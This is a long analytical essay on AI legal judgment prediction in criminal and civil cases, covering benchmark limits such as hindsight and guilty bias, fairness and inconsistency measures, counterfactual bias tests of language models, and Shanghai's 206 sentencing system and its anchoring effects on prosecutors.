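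But the summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also includes the government's reply and the results of the Court's investigation. Shortening the text doesn't remove that information, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from hindsight and how much from evidence that arrived later. The distinction hardly matters to an applicant who wants a forecast, since neither is available in time.

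The kind of test Medvedeva and McBride ask for has also been run in public. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presented a website that forecasts the Court's decisions from communicated cases and shows the forecasts next to the eventual decisions.

### How much of this applies to criminal cases

Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on criminal cases, so the loss is hard to estimate. It could well be smaller for the charge, because the prosecution names an offence in its accusation before the trial and, in China, nearly always wins. Predictions of the prison term are more vulnerable to it, because a defendant may compensate the victim or obtain forgiveness after the prosecutors have filed their case.

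The prison-term model of Chen and colleagues comes fairly close to forecasting, since its input includes the prosecution's accusation. But that text comes from the judgment, where the court may have shortened or reworded it, and the model also needs the final charges, which nobody knows for certain before the verdict. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) lists the model among those that rely on facts established by the judge. Chen and colleagues describe their input somewhat differently, but the model has still never been run on an original indictment.

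A guilty plea narrows the difference between the indictment and the judgment. If the scooter thief confesses and gives the scooter back, both should describe nearly the same facts. In a contested trial, the disputed fact is often the one that decides the charge, such as why the battery thief used his knife. High scores on CAIL2018 are therefore better evidence of how well a model predicts outcomes for defendants like the scooter thief than for those who deny everything. But a defendant who wants help deciding how to plead needs the forecast before anyone knows whether the case will be contested.

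Researchers still give models the court's version of the facts. ChJGBench, a November 2026 benchmark by Hu, Kong and colleagues, supplies the court's findings of fact and includes only judgments where these exceed 100 Chinese characters. This suits a test of drafting, but it is weak evidence of how the same model would perform before the trial.

### Predicting the facts first

Liu and colleagues had a language model predict the facts from the evidence and then predict the judgment from those facts. They used 657 Chinese civil cases, such as disputes over rent, wages and inheritance. For each of the plaintiff's claims, the model predicted whether the court supported it fully, partly or not at all.

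Four general-purpose models averaged 46.72 per cent accuracy with the list of evidence alone, 48.16 per cent when they first predicted the facts, and 50.46 per cent with the facts the court had found. Predicting the facts thus recovered 1.44 of the 3.74 points lost without the court's findings, or 38.5 per cent. None of these scores is high, since answering "fully supported" every time would have been right for 38.7 per cent of the claims. Two models trained specially for law averaged only about 30 to 33 per cent.

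The extra step of predicting the facts helped least where the parties disagreed. It raised average accuracy by 2.8 points when only the plaintiff's side had submitted evidence, but by 0.6 points when the defendant had submitted evidence too, a situation that resembles a contested criminal trial.

The order of the evidence also changed Claude 3.5's predictions. In cases with evidence from both sides, it predicted that the plaintiff would lose outright in 1.84 per cent of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18.40 per cent when the defendant's did. Plaintiffs actually lost outright in 17.18 per cent. In a criminal case, the forecast for a defendant could depend on whether the defence documents were at the front or the back of the file.

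The difference between evidence and facts is much smaller here than in the European experiment, but that isn't reassuring, because Liu and colleagues had to extract the evidence lists from judgments. The original files are not public. The court had therefore already summarised each item and stated what it was supposed to prove. Such a summary also loses much of what a photograph or recording shows. Even with predicted facts, the six models averaged 58.6 per cent on claims for unpaid wages, which usually rest on documents, and 34.3 per cent on claims over death or injury, the closest of the ten case types to a criminal assault. Newer models would surely do better than these, which date from 2024, but testing that would require the original files.

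### A model that has never seen an acquittal

Even with a complete and accurate file, a model that can only choose between crimes cannot acquit anyone. CAIL2018 contains no acquittals, and adding them would change little because China's acquittal rate in cases brought by public prosecutors has been below 0.1 per cent since 2010, according to figures cited in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*. A model that always answered "guilty" would be more than 99.9 per cent accurate at predicting whether defendants in such cases are convicted, so an ordinary accuracy figure would not reveal that it never acquits.

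Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, showed the problem by writing cases with innocent defendants. They followed three questions that courts in Germany, Japan and China ask in order. Does the conduct meet the definition of the offence? Was it justified, for example by self-defence? Was the person old enough and well enough to be held responsible?

The team took real convictions and had a language model change half of them so that one of the answers favoured the defendant. In an illegal logging case, where the offence requires at least 10 cubic metres of timber, the model reduced the amount to 3. Five annotators with legal training then checked samples over several rounds and corrected mistakes.

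DISC-LawLLM, the best of the Chinese legal models tested, had been trained only on guilty verdicts. It got 61.07 per cent of the guilty cases right and none of the innocent ones. Asking Qwen2-7B, a general model, the three questions separately raised its accuracy from 29.82 to 50.71 per cent. Training it on 1,120 of the new cases raised its accuracy to 86.96 per cent. The trained model was less accurate on cases adapted from two other collections, scoring 68.00 and 56.25 per cent.

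Some of the answers the model learned are also legally wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat deaf, mute and blind defendants as not guilty. Article 19 of China's Criminal Law lets a court reduce or waive punishment for a defendant who is deaf and mute, or blind, but the defendant is still guilty of the crime.

Real cases in which the suspect went free are easier to find one stage earlier, among prosecutors' decisions. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* collects 4,630 of these from across mainland China. A model must choose between prosecuting and dropping the case for one of three reasons: the evidence is too weak, the conduct is not a crime, or the suspect is guilty but does not need punishment.

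The 2026 models did worse at choosing among these four answers than among CAIL2018's more than 200 charges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of seven models, had a macro-F1 of 0.84 for charges and 0.72 for prosecutors' decisions. For conduct that was not a crime, Qwen3.6-Max had the best F1 score, 0.61, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.30. So large, recent models lean towards guilt too.

Even this test includes some hindsight, because prosecutors wrote the descriptions after deciding what to do. Legal experts removed sentences that revealed the decision, such as a statement that the evidence was sufficient. But they also added to the facts where these were too brief to support the decision, and this may have made some answers easier to guess.

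### A lawyer made from the same model

Jeong and Lee's *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tries to correct the bias toward guilty verdicts without further training. One language model plays both judge and defence lawyer. At each of the three questions, the judge gives a first opinion, the lawyer argues against it by quoting the facts, and the judge decides again. An answer in the defendant's favour ends the case with an acquittal.

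The test used 3,412 real judgments from South Korean trial courts, of which 2,121 were acquittals. The table shows the errors in per cent, with and without the lawyer. The judge works through the three questions in both versions.

| Model | Acquitted, called guilty: without | With lawyer | Convicted, called innocent: without | With lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.49 | 16.69 | 9.99 | 31.29 |
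| Gemma-2-9B | 90.19 | 29.89 | 1.16 | 36.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.73 | 46.39 | 45.08 | 19.05 |

With Qwen and Gemma, the lawyer kept many innocent defendants from being called guilty but also led to more wrong acquittals. With Llama, it had the opposite effect. Among commercial models, the share of acquitted defendants called guilty fell only from 59.71 to 58.46 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 76.75 to 61.95 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

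Jeong and Lee also retrained the method from *Beyond Guilt* on Qwen and tested it on the Korean cases. It predicted guilt for 82.93 per cent of the acquitted defendants but only 49.88 per cent of the convicted ones, which is worse than random guessing. The change of country may partly explain this. Another likely reason is that the invented cases are too obvious. In one of them, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, continues until she no longer reacts, locks the door and leaves, and the answer given as correct is "innocent".

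It is less clear that playing a lawyer makes the model better at telling the innocent from the guilty than other kinds of discussion do. With Qwen, a rival method in which several agents debate without fixed sides gave guilty verdicts for 42.95 per cent of the acquitted defendants and 94.66 per cent of the convicted ones, a difference of about 52 points. With the lawyer, the figures were 16.69 and 68.71 per cent, again a difference of about 52 points. The lawyer mainly made the model more likely to acquit. That may be the right choice, and Jeong and Lee defend it by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible while a false acquittal can be corrected. The second half of that argument is weaker in countries such as the United States, where prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal.

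Qwen produced 404 wrong acquittals, 370 of them at the first question. In roughly 68 per cent of those 370, its reasoning stated that the conduct met the definition of the offence, yet it then answered "no", so these acquittals did not result from doubt. Others came from accepting a claim of self-defence too readily after a fight between two people. A panel of police investigators gave the lawyer's arguments an average rating of 4.42 out of 5, although defence lawyers would have been a more natural choice to rate them.

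The problem of hindsight also appears in the Korean data. In the description of one example, a real acquittal, the victim attacked first and the defendant grappled with him "to restrain" him. A trial would have to establish whether the defendant meant to restrain the victim or hurt him.

### What the presumption of innocence requires

Under the presumption of innocence, the prosecution must prove its case, and any reasonable doubt must benefit the defendant. A model given the sentence "the defendant stabbed the victim" has no evidence to examine. It can classify the offence described, but it can't account for the only witness being drunk unless the text mentions it. At best, its output means that if the court accepts these facts, the charge will probably be intentional injury. A tool that shows only "intentional injury" leaves out that condition, and a judge who sees it before hearing the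 defence may start by asking which offence the facts amount to instead of whether they have been proved.

Adding "not guilty" to the list of answers does not solve this. According to official figures, Chinese courts acquit at most about 10 of every 10,000 defendants. If the version of Qwen with the lawyer made errors at the same rates as in South Korea, it would identify 8 of those 10, but it would also call about 3,100 of the other 9,990 not guilty. A busy judge would soon stop looking at its warnings. A model that called everyone guilty would disagree with the courts only ten times, so it would be far more accurate by that measure. But this would amount to a presumption of guilt, and the model would be wrong about the ten defendants who most needed a court to look again. No one would know how many of the 9,990 convictions were themselves mistakes, because the model can be checked only against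 the courts' own verdicts.

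## Measuring unequal treatment in judgments and in the models trained on them

Researchers can also use prediction models to check whether past judgments treated defendants alike. The Second Circuit judges measured their disagreement by sentencing the same files. Researchers cannot have courts all over China do the same, so *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) trained models to stand in for the courts.

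### A virtual judge for each region

The opening example is two thefts, each of a phone worth 4,000 yuan. One thief received six months in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan. The other, in a different region, received nine months and a fine of 4,000 yuan. Two cases prove little, because they may differ in ways that a short summary leaves out.

The team therefore grouped cases from CAIL2018 by region and trained a separate model on each region's judgments. The models were copies of the network that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 to predict prison terms in months. The team then gave all the models the same facts and measured how far apart the predicted terms were.

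The result is the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient. Let $f_i(x_c)$ be the term that model $i$ predicts for case $c$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the real terms in the test cases. Each prediction is first put on a common scale, and the disagreement $S_c$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ rescaled predictions:

$$F_i = \frac{f_i(x_c) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(F_i - \bar{F}\right)^2}$$

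Here $\bar{F}$ is the average of the $F_i$. The coefficient is the average of $S_c$ over all test cases.

Suppose three regional models predict 10, 12 and 17 months for the same theft. Their mean is 13, so they deviate from it by −3, −1 and 4 months. The squares add up to 26, a third of that is 8.67, and the square root is 2.94 months. If the real terms have a standard deviation of 10 months, $S_c$ is 0.294. (The mean $\mu$ cancels out, so only $\sigma$ matters.)

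To test the measure, Wang and colleagues gave every group the same cases and changed the prison terms by known amounts. The coefficient rose as the changes grew, with an average correlation of 0.955 between the two. But it stayed above zero even when all the groups had identical prison terms, because models trained separately never learn exactly the same thing.

### Region, sex and severity

The team compared seven Chinese regions, and then men and women, on nine charges. For five of the charges, they also ran a control by randomly splitting cases from a single region into seven groups. The table gives the coefficients for these five charges.

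| Charge | Seven regions | One region, split at random | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offences | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Picking quarrels | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

The regional differences hardly changed from 2013–2015 to 2016–2018. Wang and colleagues conclude that unequal sentencing by sex is rare, or at least less of a problem than unequal sentencing by region.

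The comparison is less clear than it looks because the regional scores come from seven models and the scores for sex from two. If the answers varied purely at random, seven models would still score about 1.6 times as high as two. The regional scores are between 1.7 and 2.7 times the scores for sex, so for some charges the number of models could explain nearly all of the difference. The comparison also lacks a random split into two groups, which would show how much of the score for sex is noise. The coefficient has no direction, so it doesn't show whether women received longer or shorter terms than men.

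The third finding is that courts seem to agree more about serious crimes. The highest regional score, 0.870, was for providing a place to take drugs, where every sentence in the data was under three years. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges take more care over serious cases. The formula could also explain the pattern. Terms for minor offences are close together, so $\sigma$ is small, and dividing by it makes any disagreement look large. The 2.94 months in the example would give 0.74 if $\sigma$ were 4 months and 0.07 if it were 40.

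The team also tried to make the models' predictions more consistent. In the first method, they trained the part of the network that reads the facts on all seven regions together, then kept it unchanged while training only the final step separately for each region. For theft, the coefficient fell from 0.376 to 0.056. The second method, adversarial training, adds a second network that predicts the region from the vector for the facts, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail. This reduced the coefficient to 0.128.

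Both methods reduced disagreement in every network the team tried. Some of the agreement arises because the seven models now share most of their parts. Neither method would remove a bias that all regions share.

### Do the courts disagree, or only the models?

Wu's review in *Reducing Judicial Inconsistency through AI* treats the coefficient as evidence that Chinese courts sentence similar cases differently. That reading is reasonable for picking quarrels, where the score for seven regions is almost five times the score for a random split. It is not reasonable for fraud, because a random split of one region's cases already gives 0.371 of the 0.457, and differences between regions cannot have caused that part.

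The theft results are another reason for caution, because much of the difference between the first models' predictions probably came from training each model on too few cases. When the models shared most of their training, their predictions nearly matched, and their average error fell from 6.7 to 5.2 months. If the seven regions really punished theft as differently as the first models predicted, making the predictions nearly match should have increased the error.

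Some real differences are also lawful, because provinces may set different thresholds for a "huge" fraud. The mix of cases matters too, since a model trained on a region where most thieves take phones has little basis for predicting how that region's courts would treat the theft of farm machinery. The coefficient can show which charges deserve a closer look, but someone would then have to read comparable cases from each region. Wang and colleagues did not do this, because they wanted a measure of the whole system.

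The same idea works for individual judges. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) applies it to civil rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors for the judge to consider but does not rank them. The study covers 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts and compares models trained on one judge's rulings with a general model trained on many judges' rulings.

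The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85 per cent, against 82.63 per cent for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as much training data. The single-judge models did not transfer well to other judges. Zambrano takes this as evidence that the outcome depends partly on which judge decides the case.

That is probably true, but the figures may overstate it. The 92.85 per cent is the result for the best specialist model, and some judges may have easier cases. The child went to live with the mother in 67 per cent of all rulings, so a judge who nearly always decides that way is easy to predict. The facts given to the models also came from the rulings themselves, so a judge's habits in describing a family could help a model trained only on that judge's rulings.

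### Changing one fact

The other main method tests a model directly. A researcher changes "male" to "female" in a case, leaves everything else the same, and compares the model's predictions for the two versions. Any difference must come from that word or from randomness in the model. Unlike the coefficient, this test shows which group does worse and by how much, but it gives no direct evidence about how courts treat men and women.

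The largest test of this kind on Chinese cases is *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which altered 1,100 judgments to produce 177,100 versions covering 65 traits. Some traits belong to the defendant or the victim, such as sex, ethnicity and wealth. Others belong to the judge, the prosecutor or the defence lawyer, or concern the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The study left out cases where the trait can matter legally, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

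They gave the cases to 16 language models and estimated the effect of each trait with a regression:

$$\ln(y + 1) = \gamma + \alpha T + \beta_{\text{case}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the predicted prison term in months, and $T$ is 1 if the altered trait is present and 0 if it isn't. Including $\beta_{\text{case}}$ accounts for everything particular to a case, so the regression compares only versions of the same case. An $\alpha$ of 0.108 means the predicted prison term is about 11 per cent longer when the trait is present.

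Gemini Flash 1.5 and Qwen2.5-7B both gave women sentences about 11 per cent longer than men's. If a man were sentenced to three years, an otherwise identical woman would receive about four months more. The larger Qwen2.5-72B gave women sentences 4 per cent shorter than men's, and GLM 4 gave them sentences 3 per cent shorter. Hu and colleagues write that models whose sentences vary with the defendant's sex generally treat women more leniently, as human courts do, but these results do not fit that summary well.

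Other effects also differ from what one would expect of a model that copies courts. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave defendants from ethnic minorities terms about 12 per cent shorter than Han Chinese defendants. GLM 4 Flash gave defendants with no savings terms 11 per cent shorter than those with a million yuan, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that Norwegian courts gave poorer defendants longer sentences. Perhaps most oddly, Gemini Flash 1.5 gave terms 12 per cent longer when the *judge* had no savings.

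No Chinese judgment mentions the judge's savings, so the model can't have learned from court records to change its predictions based on them. It may treat a sentence about them as a sign that they matter. Some of the effects may therefore come from the strangeness of the added sentence, which is a weakness of the method. The result is also a reason for concern about the models, because the sentence should not have changed their predictions.

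The team tested 96 values of the 65 traits at the 10 per cent level, so about ten would appear significant in each model by chance alone. With the randomness setting at zero, between 12 and 39 traits had a significant effect, depending on the model, and 14 of the 15 models tested this way had more than chance could easily explain. When the team turned the randomness up, Microsoft's Phi 4 changed its answer in 77 per cent of comparisons instead of 17, but the number of traits with a significant effect fell from 39 to 12. The bias may have remained, because the added randomness makes it harder to detect.

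Most of these models are small and, as of late 2026, old. Their predictions differed from the actual prison terms by an average of 65 months, and that error alone is reason for courts not to use them. Hu and colleagues found that newer and larger models were no fairer, but they hardly tested models that reason before answering.

### Prestige, victims and sympathy

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tests more recent models for two human biases. The halo effect lets an irrelevant sign of status influence a judgment, and the virtuous-victim effect makes people rate someone as more moral just because something bad happened to them. In one scenario, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it, and the model rates the student's character.

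Liu ran each prompt ten times on five models and compared the results with earlier studies of people. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't.

| What changed | Effect in people | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|
| The student became a victim | 0.5 points higher on a 9-point scale | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
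| The company sued for discrimination was prestigious | 3 times the compensation | 1.6 to 3.0 times |
| The embezzler was a doctor, not a receptionist | 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The expert witness came from a less prestigious university | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

People also tend to think less of a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to some intimacy. Neither version of ChatGPT showed this tendency. The other three models refused to rate at least one version of the scenario, so the comparison was impossible.

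The models' judgments were generally more favorable to victims than people's are, and less affected by status. But each row of the table is based on a single scenario, and the people read different scenarios from the models. Some of the differences may also be defensible. For example, a doctor who steals from patients arguably abuses a greater trust than a receptionist who does the same.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with real judges working from the same materials, which makes the human comparison much stronger. It reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal by a general convicted of helping to commit war crimes. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and others about one who mocked the tribunal. The precedent they received supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. Ninety-one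 law students had done the same task, and GPT-4o did it 100 times.

The judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o, by contrast, was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when precedent favoured the defendant, and sympathy made no significant difference. When the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent was against him, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 91 per cent of the time for the students and 40 per cent for the judges.

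The result does not hold for every model. Of eight further runs with models that could read the full documents, three showed a sympathy effect like the judges' and one showed the opposite. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. That seems unlikely, because by their account the cues appeared only in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o read in full. Gemini 3 Pro, which read every document in full, also showed no sympathy effect.

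In a second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a civil case about a car accident. Kansas law would have cut the injured woman's award for pain and similar harm from $750,000 to $250,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges reacted to which side was more sympathetic.

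The judges' departures from the law were partly systematic. The law required the lower award in 46 per cent of their cases, but they gave it in only 31 per cent, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured person. Some of the "errors" may also have been legitimate uses of discretion, because one of the two legal tests in the experiment was a flexible standard.

Posner and Saran argue in the first paper that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, since it decided like the students. This argument is not strong, because students can be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm without being better judges overall. A more serious reason not to value indifference to the defendant is that remorse, which has no bearing on whether a general's help counts as a crime, can properly affect the length of a prison term. A model that ignored remorse in sentencing would be making a legal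 mistake.

### Equal accuracy is not equal treatment

Some researchers compare error rates rather than predictions. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) calls a model fair if it performs about equally well for every group. Its four datasets come from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and the Chinese collection CAIL2018. The Chinese dataset has about 100,000 cases, labelled by the defendant's sex and the court's region, and the model has to predict which of six bands each prison term falls in.

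Several training methods are supposed to close gaps between groups, for example by giving more weight to the group on which the model does worst. None of those that Chalkidis and colleagues tried did so reliably. (Their paper also describes Wang and colleagues as having found severe gaps by sex, especially for serious crimes. Wang and colleagues reported nearly the opposite.)

Equal accuracy matters to a defendant who relies on a forecast, but a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them very unequally. In an invented example from Hu and colleagues, courts sentence both men and women to 150 months, while a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The error is 50 months for both groups, so the model passes a test of equal accuracy even though it predicts terms twice as long for women.

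*From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) has the opposite gap, since it swapped traits but did not compare error rates. The study used records of 2,533 criminal cases in a mid-sized US city to predict what would happen at the next hearing, such as bail, a guilty plea or a jail sentence. Each prediction used only earlier events, so it was a real forecast.

Changing the number of earlier cases against a defendant moved the predicted probabilities by an average of 0.32 percentage points. Changing the defendant's age moved them by 0.17 points, and changing the defendant's race moved them by 0.09. The effect of race was small, but the model predicted slightly more often that a court would find probable cause when the defendant was Black. Rosen and Culotta warn that this does not show that the model is equally accurate for every group.

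The swap also doesn't show that race has little influence on the courts, because it changes the entry for race but leaves the clerk's notes and the earlier cases as they were. If the police arrest Black residents more often, the number of earlier cases already reflects some of the effect of race. Removing race from the inputs wouldn't remove that part of the effect.

### Accuracy against correction

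Hu and colleagues report that more accurate models tend to be more biased, as one would expect if they reproduce unfair prison terms more closely. Phi 4's predictions had an average error of 48 months and were affected by 39 traits, while LFM 40B's had an error of 111 months and were affected by only 12. But much of the pattern depends on LFM 40B, whose answers were so erratic that bias would be hard to detect. Across the 15 models run without added randomness, the correlation between error and the number of traits that affected predictions is about −0.70. Without LFM 40B it is about −0.42, which could easily be chance with so few models.

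Wang and colleagues' attempts to reduce regional differences provide better evidence, because they compare versions of the same network. The table shows their results for theft. Each cell gives the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient, then the average error in months. DPCNN and GRU are general-purpose neural networks.

| Network | Separate training | Shared training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
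| Chen and colleagues' network | 0.376 / 6.74 | 0.056 / 5.18 | 0.128 / 7.40 |
| DPCNN | 0.307 / 6.22 | 0.191 / 7.95 | 0.175 / 8.30 |
| GRU | 0.298 / 6.27 | 0.084 / 5.05 | 0.117 / 6.80 |
| BERT | 0.305 / 5.48 | 0.194 / 5.01 | 0.175 / 7.76 |

Shared training made three of the four networks both more consistent and more accurate, so the two aims do not always conflict. Those networks had been inconsistent partly because they had too little training data, and shared training gave them more. Adversarial training, which hides the region from the network, made every network less accurate. BERT's error for intentional injury rose from 8.1 to 12.5 months.

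It is hard to say whether that is a loss. Some of the extra error may come from removing regional habits that the court system would be better off without, and some from discarding facts that should affect the sentence. We can't separate the two using the error figure, because it is calculated as if every past sentence were correct.

Suppose courts have always given locals six months and migrants eight for the same theft, and one defendant in four is a migrant. Measured against those past sentences, a model that copies the courts has an error of zero. A model that gives everyone six months is off by two months for a quarter of defendants, so its average error is half a month. A model that gives everyone seven months is off by one month for every defendant. A court that chose the most accurate model would therefore choose the one that gives migrants longer sentences.

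Requiring equal treatment rules out that model but doesn't determine which of the other two to use. Past sentences don't determine it either, because some were six months and others eight. Whoever corrects the model has to decide what sentence the theft deserves. Changing it from six months to seven would lengthen the sentences of three defendants in four.

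## Shanghai and Jiangsu: sentence predictions shown to prosecutors and judges

Chinese courts used software to calculate sentences long before anyone trained a model on past judgments. The early programs applied written rules, so the people who wrote the rules decided how severely to punish a theft. Shanghai's 206 system and the platform in neighbouring Jiangsu province rely much more on past court decisions.

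### From Zichuan to Shanghai

In 1993 Zhao Tingguang, a law professor at Wuhan University, led the development of an expert system for criminal law, a program that applies rules written by specialists. More than a hundred courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms adopted it, according to Ji (2021), in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*. In 2006 the Zichuan District Court in Shandong province compiled detailed sentencing rules for common crimes and worked with a technology company to develop software to calculate sentences. The court's president, Wang Jiandong, argued that judges in poor, mountainous areas were often badly qualified and abused their discretion, and that the software would hold them to a common standard.

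Ji, a legal scholar in Shanghai, takes these reasons seriously but doubts the remedy. China's imperial codes fixed punishments in such detail that judges had almost no choice. As early as 1993, Ji remarked that the codes' drafters might have written automatic sentencing software if they had had computers. A program can apply a rule to facts, but Ji argues that it cannot properly decide which of two conflicting rules should prevail, and that it ignores local circumstances. Ji would let judges use such software to save research time but would not require them to base their decisions on it.

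Shanghai's High People's Court developed the 206 system with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart Courts, Smart Justice*, dates it to 2017 and divides its functions into assistance, management and oversight. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) reports that more than 400 court, prosecution and police officials advised about 300 iFlytek employees on the legal standards to build into it. The system is now in its fourth version, and iFlytek has supplied similar ones to courts and prosecutors in several other provinces, including Anhui, Guizhou and Henan.

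### What the 206 system does

The project initially focused on evidence, and official reports presented it as a way to prevent wrongful convictions. The reports blamed these on weak or illegal evidence, careless examination of evidence, and differences between the people handling cases. The software checks whether a file contains every item that the charge requires. In a case like the battery thief's, it might flag that the police had not included a medical report on the victim's wound.

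A Shanghai police officer said in 2019 that the software made it impossible for the police to fabricate or omit evidence. That is plausible for some omissions but much less so for fabrication, because a checklist can confirm that the file contains a signed confession but not that the confession is true.

The system also recommends similar cases and a sentence. To train it, the developers extracted from criminal case documents the statutory range, the baseline, the final sentence and the circumstances that might have affected it. If these documents reliably state the baseline, the system has an advantage over models trained on judgments that omit it.

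The recommendation uses more than 50 variables, including whether the victim has forgiven the suspect and the suspect's employment history. Forgiveness is an ordinary mitigating factor under the national guideline. Employment history is harder to justify as a reason for a longer sentence, and in a city with millions of migrant workers it could partly indicate where a person comes from. The public descriptions do not include the weight given to employment history.

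The Shanghai High Court also has a tool for deciding whether to detain a suspect, which is closer to recidivism risk scoring. It uses 32 indicators of how dangerous the person is, according to Guo and Yang (2025) in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*. A prosecutor may therefore get both an estimate of the suspect's future conduct and a prediction of the court's sentence in the same case.

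Guo and Yang find that most of the work AI does in Chinese courts is administrative, such as transferring files, searching for legal rules and generating documents. Stephen Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* reports the Supreme People's Court's claim that AI plays a role in every verdict in China, but a system can have such a role without influencing the sentence.

### A plea with the prediction on the screen

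The predicted sentence probably matters most in plea cases, which now make up 87 per cent of criminal cases in China. *Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin, 2025) examines how prosecutors and judges use the 206 system at several stages of a case. *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin's summary of their research, describes how a prosecutor might negotiate by telling a suspect that the system predicts three to five years in prison and offering to recommend the lower end if the suspect pleads guilty now.

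An accurate prediction could help the suspect by giving both sides the same starting point. But if the predicted range is too high, an ordinary offer can look generous.

Under the guideline, the sentence for the man who joined a friend's fight, played the lesser part, surrendered and compensated the victims came to 36 months. The judge could have adjusted it by up to 20 per cent, to between about 29 and 43 months. If the 206 system followed the guideline but missed the fact that he was only an accessory, it would reduce the baseline of 60 months by 25 per cent for surrender and compensation, giving 45 months. The judge's range would then be 36 to 54 months.

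The prosecutor shows the defendant a range of three to four and a half years and offers to recommend three if he pleads guilty. Three years is the middle of the correct range before any reduction for the plea, so he gains nothing by pleading, although the offer looks like the best result he can hope for.

The guideline is public, so his lawyer could repeat the calculation and might notice the mistake. The lawyer would find it much harder to answer a prosecutor who says that people in the defendant's position usually get three to four and a half years, because that range depends on which cases the system counts as similar.

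### Faster cases and more agreement

Wu and Lin had access to data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Cases handled with the system took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6 per cent of those made without it.

If the system caused the difference, it benefits defendants, because someone who pleads guilty in return for a recommendation of three years wants the judge to accept that recommendation. A model trained on past verdicts could well help prosecutors anticipate what a judge will do.

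But the comparison is only fair if the two groups of cases were alike, and prosecutors may have used the system more in simple cases. Suppose judges accept 80 per cent of recommendations in simple cases and 40 per cent in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If 90 per cent of the AI-supported cases were simple and only 64 per cent of the others were, the acceptance rates would be 76 and 65.6 per cent. The system would appear to raise acceptance by about ten points even though it had no effect.

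The same problem affects the time saved, because simple cases take less time anyway. Prosecutors might also have become better at making recommendations through practice, if most of the AI-supported cases were more recent. A court could rule out these explanations by randomly choosing which cases prosecutors handle with the system.

Even a fair comparison would measure how often judges agree with prosecutors, not whether the sentences were right. Under Chinese law, courts should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommendation in a plea case, so a judge may accept a sentence that he or she would not have chosen. The judge may also consult the same system as the prosecutor, since the 206 system makes recommendations to both. If it recommended four years to both when three would have been right, their agreement would still count as a success in the acceptance rate.

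### The pull of the first number

Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that prosecutors find it very hard to depart from the system's recommendation once they have seen it, even when the facts call for a different sentence. Interviews and observation cannot measure how many months this anchoring adds or removes, because nobody knows what the same prosecutor would have recommended without the system.

One experiment tested whether an irrelevant number can influence a sentence. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), the German psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them throw dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand. The participants all knew that the number had nothing to do with the case. The dice were loaded so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 3 sentenced the shoplifter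 to about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 to about eight.

A prediction based on thousands of cases is better than a throw of the dice, so a prosecutor who moves towards it is not necessarily making a mistake. In a typical case, the prediction may correct an unusually harsh or lenient first impression. It is more dangerous in unusual cases, where the system has missed something important. A prosecutor who would have recommended 36 months for the accessory in the fight, but sees a prediction of 45 and moves halfway, recommends 40 or 41. The extra months come from the system's mistake, even though the prosecutor knew the fact it missed.

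As a safeguard, Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before consulting the AI. The software could enforce this by hiding the prediction until the user has entered a provisional sentence and brief reasons. This would also create a record of how often users change their minds after seeing the prediction, which researchers could use to measure how strong the anchoring is.

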